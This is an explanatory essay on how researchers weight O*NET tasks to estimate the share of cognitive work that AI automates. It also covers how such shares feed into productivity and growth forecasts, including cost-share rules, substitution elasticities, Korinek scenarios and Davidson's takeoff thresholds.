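The hypothetical publisher's automation share was easy to calculate because its 1,000 hours of cognitive work were given. For a real economy, nobody has counted the hours workers spend on each O*NET task, and researchers don't agree on which tasks are cognitive. They have to choose how to weight the tasks and which ones to include, and either choice can halve or double the percentage.

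### Four ways to weight a task

A hypothetical law office employs a lawyer at $100 an hour and an assistant at $25, each for 40 hours a week. AI does the assistant's billing and scheduling without supervision, and nothing else. The hours are how long the work would take without AI, and importance is rated on O*NET's scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Who does it without AI | Importance | Hours | Pay | Does AI do it? |
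|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising clients | Lawyer | 5 | 30 | $3,000 | No |
| Drafting contracts | Lawyer | 5 | 10 | $1,000 | No |
| Entering billing records | Assistant | 3 | 30 | $750 | Yes |
| Scheduling | Assistant | 3 | 6 | $150 | Yes |
| Greeting visitors | Assistant | 4 | 4 | $100 | No |

AI does two of the five tasks, or 40%. The share is 30% (6/20) if the tasks are weighted by importance, 45% (36/80) if weighted by hours, and 18% ($900 of $5,000) if weighted by pay.

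Counting tasks equally needs no extra data, but the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. Importance ratings, which O*NET publishes for most tasks, are another way to weight them, but they vary much less than the hours spent on each task. A core task must have an average importance rating of at least 3 out of 5, so most of the weight falls on tasks rated between 3 and 5, while one task may easily take ten times as long as another.

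Importance ratings also aren't meant to measure time. O*NET asks workers to rate how important a task is to performing the occupation, and doesn't define "important" further. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) points out that barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilizing instruments as highly important, though they surely spend far longer cutting hair. A professor may spend much of the week on emails that matter little. Of the ten earlier weighting methods the paper lists, only five were meant to measure time.

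Weighting tasks by working time can change the percentage a lot. When core tasks count double, language models could speed up 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take up 16% of the therapist's working time.

### Estimating hours from frequency answers

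Bouquet and Sheffi turn O*NET's frequency answers into shares of working time in three steps.

They start with the percentage of people who chose each frequency, counting those who say the task isn't part of their job as "never". Then they replace each answer with a number of times per year. "Yearly or less" becomes 1, "daily" becomes 260, and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080, one for every hour of a full-time year. Averaging these numbers over all respondents gives the expected yearly count $\mu_k$ for task $k$. The task's share of working time is

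$$\pi_k = \frac{\mu_k\, d_k}{\sum_j \mu_j\, d_j}$$

where $d_k$ is how long the task takes each time. O*NET has no data on $d_k$, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that it is the same for every task in an occupation and set it to 1.

Farm labor contractors, for example, supervise their workers about 471 times a year on this measure and pay wages 343 times. Their seven tasks add up to about 1,960 occurrences a year, so supervising counts as 24% of their time and paying wages as 17%. The standard error on the 17% is about 7 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 32%.

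A few respondents can have a large effect on the estimate. In O*NET's example of 61 shuttle drivers and chauffeurs, the 83% who do the task daily contribute 0.83 × 260, or 216 occurrences. The 7% who do it hourly or more contribute 0.07 × 2,080, or 146. Roughly four people therefore account for about two-fifths of the estimate.

On these estimates, the median occupation has 19 tasks. The three biggest take up 31% of working time in the average occupation, about twice what they would if 19 tasks took equal time. Bouquet and Sheffi also matched their estimates to census data on about 65% of American labor, and found that 850 of the 8,491 tasks, or 10%, took up 61% of the time. For calculating an automation share, it is far more practical to measure what AI does on those 850 tasks than on all of them.

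The weak point of weighting tasks by frequency is the assumption that they all take equally long. Suppose an office manager answers 40 three-minute calls a week and writes a monthly report that takes three eight-hour days. Over a year that is 2,080 calls and 12 reports, so the reports get less than 1% of the combined weight. But the calls take 104 hours and the reports take 288, which is 73% of the time spent on the two tasks.

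Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare tasks that take a long time. To test this, they recalculated the shares on the assumption that nonroutine tasks take longer than routine ones. If nonroutine tasks take twice as long, the original shares still explain 86% of the variation in the new ones. If they take five times as long, the figure is 56%. Bouquet and Sheffi think ratios above ten are unlikely, but the office manager's report takes 480 times as long as a call. Their test also applies the same ratio to all nonroutine tasks, although real durations vary much more.

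Bouquet and Sheffi offer some indirect evidence for their weights. Occupations that concentrate their time on a few tasks pay about 6% more for each standard deviation of concentration. The relationship reverses when importance ratings are used as weights, and they conclude that these ratings measure something other than time. That is probably right, but a plausible relationship with wages doesn't show that the hours are accurate.

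### Adding the missing durations

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to estimate how long each task takes. They ask a language model which of two tasks takes longer each time it is done, because they found that models gave inconsistent answers when asked for durations directly. A computer then looks for durations that match these comparisons and make the tasks in an occupation fill a normal working day.

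A job might have two tasks, one done five times in an eight-hour day and the other once. If the model ranks the rarer task as longer, that task must take at least an hour and 20 minutes, which is how long each of the six turns would last if all were equal, and it could take nearly the whole day. Its share of working time is therefore between 17% and 100%, and the equal-duration method would give 17%, the bottom of the range. Real jobs have more tasks and more comparisons, but rankings alone may still allow many answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore examined how far the possible solutions differ, and also collected data from workers in several occupations.

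Their weights lower the exposure scores of most occupations but raise those of the most exposed. Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations also drop off the list, and their replacements shift it from clerical toward analytical work. The shift makes sense if clerical tasks are frequent and short while analytical tasks are rarer and take longer.

Another way to weight tasks is to ask workers how much time each one takes. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) did this for *Future of Work with AI Agents*, in a survey of 1,500 people about which tasks they wanted AI to do. For each task that respondents had done before, they asked how much of the daily schedule it took, offering 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% as answers. Someone who does 19 tasks and gives the lowest answer for all of them would report a total of 190%. The question was good enough to distinguish big tasks from small ones, but a survey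 meant to produce weights would have to make each person's answers add up to 100%.

Bouquet and Sheffi suggest checking their estimates against the American Time Use Survey, but its diary doesn't break paid work down into tasks. Hours are the best weights in principle, but for now every economy-wide set of hour weights relies on guesses about how long tasks take.

### Hours or wages

Once researchers have the hours spent on each task, they can multiply them by wages. Bouquet and Sheffi did this with GPT-4's 2023 exposure ratings. Tasks that a language model could speed up, alone or with extra software, took up 57% of working time and 66% of pay. Nearly all of the difference between those shares came from tasks that need extra software, which accounted for 42% of time and 51% of pay.

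Much of this gap reflects the difference between office and manual work. If I keep only the tasks that the study classifies as cognitive, the exposed share is 78% by time and 81% by pay. Weighting by hours or by wages therefore makes less difference for cognitive work than for the whole economy, at least on this measure of exposure. It can still make a large difference if AI automates assistants' work before lawyers' work, as in the law office.

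The wage figures are also limited because employers don't pay separately for each task. Bouquet and Sheffi therefore divide each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to the time spent on them. An hour a lawyer spends filing counts at the lawyer's wage, even though the firm could hire someone else to do it for much less.

Weighting tasks by hours is the natural way to measure how much of people's working time AI has taken over. Weighting them by wages is better for measuring how much of the economy's spending on labor is affected, although wages can change as AI makes a task cheaper.

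### Two filters for computer work

Researchers estimating the automated share of cognitive work also have to decide which tasks to leave out. Two studies started from the same 18,796 O*NET task statements and used partly the same method to identify work done on computers, but one kept 2,131 tasks and the other 10,131.

Shao and colleagues produced the smaller set. They gave GPT-4o the name of each occupation and asked whether the job mainly involves using computers. For each task, they asked whether a person could do it on a computer. They kept a task if both answers were yes, O*NET had labeled it core or supplemental, and people do it more than once a month. This left tasks from 287 occupations.

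Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked GPT-4o the same two questions. Its answers excluded some occupations that other researchers consider exposed to AI, such as nursing and teaching, so the team exempted 427 occupations from both filters and ended up with 512. Their listed steps also don't include a minimum task frequency, although a diagram of the study mentions daily or weekly tasks.

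The exemptions probably explain most of the difference. Many exempted occupations, such as accountants and data scientists, would have passed anyway, but the list also includes restaurant cooks, dancers, childcare workers, and bus and truck mechanics. Because the exemption also covers the question about tasks, a cook's physical tasks can be counted as "computer-assisted". The second filter evidently removed very little from the larger set, which has about 20 tasks per occupation, the same as O*NET as a whole. The smaller set has seven.

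Both groups of researchers wanted tasks to ask workers about, not a measure of cognitive work, and Ranjit and colleagues narrowed theirs to 171 that the workers they surveyed knew well. Using either set later as the denominator for AI's share of cognitive work could be misleading. If AI did 1,000 tasks that were in both sets and no others, it would be doing 47% of the smaller set and 10% of the larger one.

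The smaller set isn't obviously better. GPT-4o judged each occupation by its job title alone, and rejecting an occupation removed all its tasks. A nurse's paperwork could therefore be excluded because most of a nurse's other work is physical. The frequency rule also removes rare but long tasks, such as annual budgets. It would be better to judge every task separately, whatever the occupation, and weight the remaining tasks by hours.

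### Separating thinking from physical and legal limits

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, rate tasks this way on three scales from 0 to 4. The first measures how much thinking a task takes, from self-evident work, through following a procedure, using judgment and doing expert analysis, to making new discoveries. The second measures physical difficulty, from purely digital work to handling objects under time pressure. The third measures how far customers' expectations, professional standards or laws limit the use of AI.

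Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga first divided compound tasks using O*NET's detailed work activities, which gave 23,850 pieces of work. For example, they split "Diagnose and repair heating systems" into a diagnosis, which requires judgment but is purely digital, and a repair, which follows a procedure but must be done in unpredictable places. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rated each piece. When the ratings disagreed, each model received the others' reasoning and rated the piece again. To add the pieces up, the researchers combined employment figures with estimates of working time based on O*NET's frequency, importance and relevance ratings.

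They assume current AI can handle work up to the level of judgment but not expert analysis. The table adds their three limits one at a time.

| Work included | Share of US labor time |
|---|---|
| Requires no more than judgment | 93.7% |
| Also purely digital | 44.7% |
| Also free of professional or legal restrictions | 40.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 40.2% already accounts for physical and legal limits. If only cognitive difficulty counted, nearly all work would be within AI's reach, because most physical work doesn't require expert analysis. For example, a warehouse worker who follows a packing procedure counts as doing easy cognitive work and hard physical work.

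Legal and professional restrictions remove only 4.5 points. They apply to 19.6% of labor time, but most of that work is also physical or requires expert analysis. The scale also measures only whether the rules stop a licensed professional from using AI. A doctor can usually use AI to help interpret a scan, but the rules often still require a doctor to make the diagnosis. Restrictions would therefore reduce an automation share by more than 4.5 points.

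The classification also doesn't measure automation, because the models judged whether AI could halve the time a task takes, as in the 2023 exposure ratings. The 40.2% therefore includes work in which a person would still take part.

Lowering the cutoff for how much thinking AI can handle changes the percentage much more than raising it does. If AI could follow procedures but not use judgment, the 40.2% would fall to 16.2%. The models also had the most trouble with this distinction, disagreeing in the first round on whether a piece needed judgment or only a procedure for 18% of the pieces. Including purely digital work that needs expert analysis would raise the 44.7% only to 48.7%, because people spend little of their total time on it.

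The denominator matters as much. The 40.2% is a share of all labor time. As a share of "cognitive work" alone, if that means purely digital work (48.9% of labor time), the figure is 82% under the same ratings. A reader who sees 40% in one report and 82% in another might think AI had improved greatly in between.

### How much work is cognitive

Researchers also disagree about how much of the economy is cognitive work. The 56% to 70% range below comes from a 2025 paper by Kording and Marinescu, which Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga compare with their own figures.

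| What counts | Share of US work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Purely digital tasks | 49% | Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga |
| Tasks without handling of objects or professional and legal restrictions | 53% | Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga |
| Work that people can do remotely, by several measures | 56–70% | Kording and Marinescu |
| Tasks an AI model labels cognitive, not manual | 71% of time, 80% of pay | Bouquet and Sheffi |

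The studies don't cover exactly the same occupations, but their different definitions probably account for most of the gap. For example, calming an angry customer at a counter or teaching a class in person takes thinking and talking, so it counts as cognitive in the last row, but a rater may not consider it purely digital.

If AI did 20% of all the country's work, all of it purely digital, it would be doing 41% of cognitive work under the narrowest definition of cognitive work and 28% under the broadest. No single definition is correct, but a forecaster should choose one before looking at the results and report at least one alternative.

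Any boundary based on O*NET also depends on how current the task list is. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found that O*NET still listed pasting up layouts by hand as a task for graphic designers, which makes a job that people now do on a screen look partly physical. They think such entries make their estimate of AI's reach too low.

### When the base changes

Weights describe how people spend their time at a particular moment, but AI changes how they spend it. Suppose a policy analyst, whose work is all cognitive, works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them drafting. AI takes over all the drafting, and she fills the 10 hours with other tasks. Because drafts now take less effort to produce, her office asks for three times as many, which would take a person 30 hours.

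| Hours used as weights | AI's share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Her old hours | 10/40 = 25% | How much of the work she used to do has AI taken over? |
| Her present hours | 0/40 = 0% | How much of what she now spends time on does AI do? |
| Hours a person would need for everything now produced | 30/70 = 43% | How much of the work now getting done does AI do? |

These answers resemble the results of different ways of calculating a price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods.

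The 25% works like a fixed-base price index, which tracks the price of the same basket of goods every year. It is easy to compare over time because only the automation of the original tasks can change it. But it leaves out the 20 extra hours' worth of drafts and whatever the analyst now does instead of drafting, so after a few years it may describe a job that nobody has any more.

The 0% figure weights tasks by present hours, so drafting drops out of the calculation, as the insurance clerk's tasks would have once AI had taken them over completely. These weights can be right for deciding how to help people in their present jobs, but they can't show how far automation has gone. A price index would have the same problem if statisticians replaced the old basket with one based on current spending, because a product that had become free would drop out, along with the fall in its price.

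A chained index solves this by comparing each year with the one before, using up-to-date weights, and multiplying the yearly changes together. The price fall counts in the year it happens and stays in the index afterwards. An automation share can work the same way:

$$A_{\text{chained}} = 1 - (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_n)$$

where $s_t$ is the share of people's hours at the start of year $t$ that AI takes over during that year. In the first year, AI takes over 10 of the analyst's 40 hours, so $s_1$ is 25%. In the second year, it takes over 8 of her new 40 hours, all of them from tasks she started after she stopped drafting, so $s_2$ is 20%. The chained share is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8, or 40%. The fixed-base share stays at 25%, because the new tasks weren't in the original job.

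The chained share includes automation that the fixed-base share leaves out, but it isn't a share of any particular set of tasks. If AI took over 20% of the analyst's hours every year for ten years and she always filled the time with other work, the chained share would reach 89% while she still worked 40 hours a week.

The 43% weights everything now produced by the hours a person would have needed to produce it. This is like measuring this year's output at old prices, which gives too much weight to goods that have become cheap and plentiful. The US government adopted a chained measure of GDP in the 1990s partly because old prices gave too much weight to growth in computer production. The analyst's office never chose to pay for 30 hours of human drafting. If it asked for 100 times as many drafts as before, AI's share would be 1,000/1,040, or 96%, even though AI would still be doing only one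 of her original tasks.

To measure how far AI has taken over people's work, I would use the fixed-base share and chain it whenever the task list changes. Publishing the third figure beside it would show how much of AI's output is work that people weren't doing before.

Current estimates built on O*NET tend to combine employment figures with task frequency ratings that are mostly older, without saying so. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are translators, and AI takes over all translation and nothing else. The automation share is 20% with the old employment figures and zero once the translators have moved to other occupations. If AI takes over secretaries' typing, that task keeps its old weight until O*NET surveys secretaries again. The share then falls, even if nothing changed that year. Holding both employment and task frequencies at their values for one year, such as 2022, would prevent these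 false declines.

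## From task shares to forecasts of economic growth

Forecasters use task shares in two ways. Some forecast productivity by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the money it saves. Others pick a share, such as 20% or 100% of cognitive tasks, and treat the date when AI reaches it as the start or end of a period of rapid change. Both groups usually weight tasks by their value in a fixed base year, because AI changes the value of the tasks it does.

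### The cost-share rule

If bookkeeping makes up 10% of a company's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper, the company's total costs fall by 2%. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that the same arithmetic works for a whole economy, provided that markets are efficient and the changes are small:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{cost share of affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving on them}$$

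Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital.

Acemoglu (2025) applied this rule to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024. He counted about 20% of the economy as exposed to AI and assumed that employers would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that, or 4.6% of the economy. He estimated a gain of about 0.7% over a decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which implies an average saving of about 15% on the affected tasks. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it relies on 2023 exposure ratings and experiments with the chatbots of that time.

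*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, published in September 2025 by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same rule with larger inputs. It puts the exposed share of the economy at 40% and keeps the 23%, so AI affects 9.2% of GDP. It assumes that AI saves 25% of labor costs on those tasks. If labor is 60% of their total cost, the gain is 9.2% × 25% × 60%, or 1.4%.

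The group expects both factors to grow over the coming decades, the affected share to about 15% of GDP and the saving to 40%. Multiplying these by the same 60% gives 3.6%, close to the group's forecast that AI will raise GDP by 3.7% by 2075. The group also multiplies the gain by an adoption rate modeled on earlier technologies such as the web and cloud computing, which puts the largest boost, about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, in the early 2030s.

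The two exposed shares differ by a factor of two although they come from the same ratings. Besides the halving test, *GPTs are GPTs* used a second rubric that sorted tasks into five bands by how much of each task AI could complete. The middle band covered 50% to 90% and had a score of 0.5. Acemoglu read that score as "half the task" and left the band out, because he counted only tasks that AI could do more than half of. Penn Wharton used the band's definition instead and gave it a weight of 70%. It also weighted the next band, 90% to 99%, at 95%, where Acemoglu had used 75%. Penn Wharton's reading is closer to the rubric, but a forecast for the whole economy can depend this much on how researchers interpret a score.

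The 23% figure for the share of exposed tasks worth automating matters even more, since without it the gain would be 6% instead of 1.4%. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, which estimated when replacing people's visual checks with cameras and software would save money. Those systems often had to be built for one workplace, while a general-purpose chatbot costs little to try on one more task, so the share could easily be much higher for language models.

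Penn Wharton expects AI to add 0.09 percentage points to TFP growth in 2027 and 0.18 points in 2030. Because TFP growth often changes by a full point from one year to the next, it would take many years of productivity statistics to tell a boost of 0.2 points from none. If the forecast is much too low, the statistics could show that fairly quickly.

### If half of all tasks became free

The rule assumes that each task's share of spending stays the same. This is nearly true when costs fall a little, but not when they fall a lot. If AI eliminated the cost of tasks that make up half of all spending, the rule would give a gain of 50% × 100%, or 50%. The actual gain would be at least 100%, and how much more would depend on how easily people could use the free tasks in place of the others.

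Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper than another, firms use about 5% more of it relative to the other. If $\sigma$ is 0, they use tasks in fixed proportions whatever the prices. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the standard formula for the cost of producing one unit of output:

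$$P = \left(\sum_i \omega_i\, c_i^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Here $\omega_i$ is task $i$'s share of spending in the base year and $c_i$ is its cost. Every cost starts at 1, so $P$ does too. When half of the tasks become free and $\sigma$ is below 1, their terms in the sum drop to zero. The remaining terms add up to one half, so

$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{P} = 2^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

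The same labor and capital now produce $1/P$ times as much. The middle column of the table shows the result.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if freed workers and machines move to the other tasks | Output if they stay idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | No change |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 8 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes a product of the costs, each raised to the power of its share. If any cost is zero, the product is zero and output has no limit.

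The first row applies, for example, to a consulting firm that spends half its budget on writing reports and half on meeting clients. Each client needs one report and one meeting. If reports become free, the writers can start meeting clients, and the firm can serve twice as many. It can't serve more than that because extra reports can't replace meetings.

A forecast of economic growth has to account for what happens to displaced workers as well as how many tasks AI does, because those workers may be less productive at the remaining tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates how much GDP would rise if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. In its main example, AI takes over all cognitive work, which the paper puts at a third of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, GDP rises by a little under 20%. If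 the displaced workers were as productive in the remaining jobs as the people already there, the same elasticity would give a rise of nearly 80%.

The formula also implies that the same increase in the automation share has a larger effect at higher shares. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with freed workers moving to the remaining tasks, output is $1/(1-s)^2$ times its old level when AI does a share $s$ of all work for free. Output rises by 23% at a share of 10%, and reaches four times its old level at 50% and 100 times at 90%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth can't speed up much until AI has automated the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back the rest.

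Errors in a task list therefore distort output forecasts most when AI does a high share of the work. If AI does 90% of the work on the list, but the list omits a tenth of all work and AI does none of that tenth, the true share is 81%. Output would then be 28 times its old level, not the 100 times implied by a 90% share.

### Why automated tasks lose value

An elasticity below 1 also means that people spend a smaller share of their money on a task as it gets cheaper. In the formula, the share of spending that goes to task $i$ is

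$$s_i = \omega_i \left(\frac{c_i}{P}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

If half of all tasks become 100 times cheaper and the elasticity of substitution between them and the other half is 0.5, firms use 10 times as much of them relative to the others. Because their price is a hundredth of what it was, spending on them falls to a tenth of spending on the others, and their share of total spending drops from 50% to about 9%.

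Jones and Tonetti think this has already happened with computers. The share of US income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. This fits an elasticity below 1, but one technology is limited evidence about all tasks.

Weighting an automation share by current spending would understate AI's progress, just as weighting it by current hours does. AI could do half of the work people did in 2024 yet account for less than a tenth of today's spending. Korinek and colleagues avoid this by weighting each task by its share of pay in 2024.

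Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between tasks for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on estimates of how easily firms replace labor with capital, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as an upper limit because the estimates also include firms automating new tasks when wages rise. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth generally use between 0.5 and 0.67. If half of all tasks became free, output would rise 2.7-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and about 8-fold at 0.67.

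Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that weak links explain most of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and those of AI companies. The speed of automation matters too. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth accelerates without limit, but not until around 2060. Bayesian Investor, in the blog reply *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but expects at least 30%, because the blogger thinks automation will come earlier.

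Jones and Tonetti built a history of the automation share for these simulations by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's tasks and estimate, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950, and today they do about half in retail and more than 85% in making computers and electronics.

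Jones and Tonetti's series is one of the few that track the automated share of tasks over a long period, but its estimates are uncertain. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If automation advanced at half the speed that ChatGPT reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points. The series also covers automation by every kind of machine, so it can't show how much AI has added.

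### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues turn assumptions about AI into forecasts for 2030. They classify twelve of the SOC's major groups, from management to office work, as cognitive, and assume that AI affects only these groups, which employ 62% of American workers. Work is "affected" if AI can help with it or do it, and people use AI for only part of this work.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
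|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of cognitive work done with AI | 2% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Part of AI use that is automation | Not estimated separately | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Share of cognitive work automated | Not estimated separately | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| Cost saving where AI is used | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |

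The third and fifth rows can be calculated from the others. In the extreme scenario, for example, AI affects 50% of all work and people use it for 60% of that, which is 30% of all work and 48% of cognitive work. The paper's summary describes this as AI "performing almost half of today's cognitive work". People still do a tenth of that 48% themselves with AI's help, so the share that is strictly automated is 43%.

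The scenarios lead to very different economies.

| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | No change | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

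In the extreme scenario, average wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other workers earn 34% more because they have become scarce. Total labor income barely changes, since workers get a smaller share of a larger economy. Nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

The cost-share rule works reasonably well here. In the substantial scenario, multiplying labor's 60% share of income by 30%, 40% and a log saving of 0.45 gives a productivity gain of 3.2%, compared with 2.9% in the exact solution. GDP rises much more than productivity because the machines that do the automated work earn high returns, which attracts investment. The size of the increase depends on how readily investors supply more capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21% higher if they respond weakly and 43% higher if capital is unlimited.

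Under the rule, whether AI works alone or helps a person makes no difference to productivity, as long as the cost saving is the same. Two economies could have equal productivity gains with automation shares of 5% and 40%. But the distinction does affect how much income goes to workers and how much capital the economy needs, so an automation share is more useful for forecasting wages than productivity.

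The model assumes that AI and human contract reviews are no easier to substitute for each other than a contract review and a medical interview, which probably lowers the estimated gains. In practice, a law firm can often send its next contract to whichever reviewer is cheaper. The model accounts for such switching only through the assumed rise in AI use.

The 14% in the first row is Anthropic's observed exposure, averaged over occupations. The automation percentages are based on Anthropic's labels for chats and API records, which don't show whether anyone checks the result. The range for 2030 is based on the 2023 exposure ratings, so even an "extreme" forecast relies on opinions about GPT-4 to estimate how much work AI will affect.

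The model's assumption that AI is already involved in 10% of work is partly a judgment. In a Census Bureau survey in late 2025, 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because firms that use AI do so for only some tasks, and only some of the time.

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. The assumed curves imply that by the start of 2028 people will use AI for about 4% of cognitive work in the modest scenario, 6% in the substantial one and 12% in the extreme one. A measure would have to be accurate to within about a percentage point to tell the first two apart. No existing series of AI use is nearly that accurate, since even estimates of how much work is cognitive differ by far more than a percentage point.

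Employment is easier to track. The Current Population Survey reports every month how many people work in the twelve cognitive groups, without a task list. A drop of a fifth by 2030 would be unmistakable, but a drop of 4% would be harder to attribute to AI because a recession could also cause one. Korinek and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out any of the three scenarios yet.

They also surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed the answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, but 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

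### Davidson's thresholds

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff as the period between when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily perform 100%. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganization. Davidson's median estimate was that takeoff would last about three years.

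The model describes a feedback loop. Higher spending on AI training, cheaper chips and better algorithms together raise the "effective compute" behind the best systems. Each level of effective compute corresponds to a share of cognitive tasks that AI could perform. As that share grows, AI adds more to economic output and to research on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute again. Automating AI research has a particularly large effect because it speeds up the loop.

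Economists have since argued mostly about bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti place Davidson's earlier work among studies showing that explosive growth is theoretically possible, and contrast those studies with their own, which uses industry data. Davidson and three co-authors responded to the bottleneck argument in 2026 with a new growth model. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in this model can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is therefore probably too low.

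It is hard to say whether takeoff in Davidson's sense has begun. The broadest of the 2023 exposure ratings was 47% of tasks. By that measure, AI had passed the 20% threshold by 2023, and a three-year takeoff would be ending now. The best score on the Remote Labor Index passed 20% only between July and November 2026, so the same takeoff would end in 2029.

Neither measure matches the definition. Halving the time a person spends on a task is easier for AI than performing the task itself, and freelance projects are a small and unusual sample of cognitive work. The threshold also concerns what organizations could do within a year, so records of current AI use can't show when AI crosses it. The best evidence would be a test like the Remote Labor Index that covers a representative sample of all cognitive work and includes the cost of each attempt.

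### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports forecasts from economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and then forecast the economy under each.

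The scenarios describe what AI can do, and the instructions warned that adoption might lag behind. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

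On average, economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%. Yet the median forecast in every group was GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, half a point above the usual medium-term projections. Under the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5%, and expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts attributed about half of that decline, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

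If growth ran 1.5 percentage points above its usual rate for 20 years, the economy would end up about 35% larger than otherwise. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, AI has nearly the same effect by 2030. The economists in the survey therefore expect that even if AI outperforms people at most work, it will need decades to produce an effect that takes a few years in the model. They cited slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier technologies.

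Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better exposure scores or pass rates would therefore resolve little of the disagreement. A reliable automation share might help more, because it would show how quickly employers hand over work that AI can do, though not how much the remaining tasks hold back growth. Tests of AI on programming jobs can indicate which scenario is closest for software, but the scenarios also cover robots, creative writing and scientific research, and AI may match a faster scenario in one area and a slower one in another.

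Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and earn scores for accuracy, collects employment forecasts in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. These can later be checked against official statistics. The median forecast is that US employment, compared with 2025, will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. BLS projects growth of about 3% over a decade, which Metaculus treats as roughly what would happen with little or no AI.

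If the labor force grows as Korinek and colleagues assume, employment in 2030 would be about 1% higher than in 2025 in the substantial scenario and 7% lower in the extreme one. The Metaculus forecast falls between them, much closer to the substantial scenario. The forecast reflects more than AI's effects, because a recession or lower immigration would also reduce employment. Metaculus has asked forecasters what they would expect if AI stopped improving, which should help separate these causes, but it hasn't published the comparison yet.

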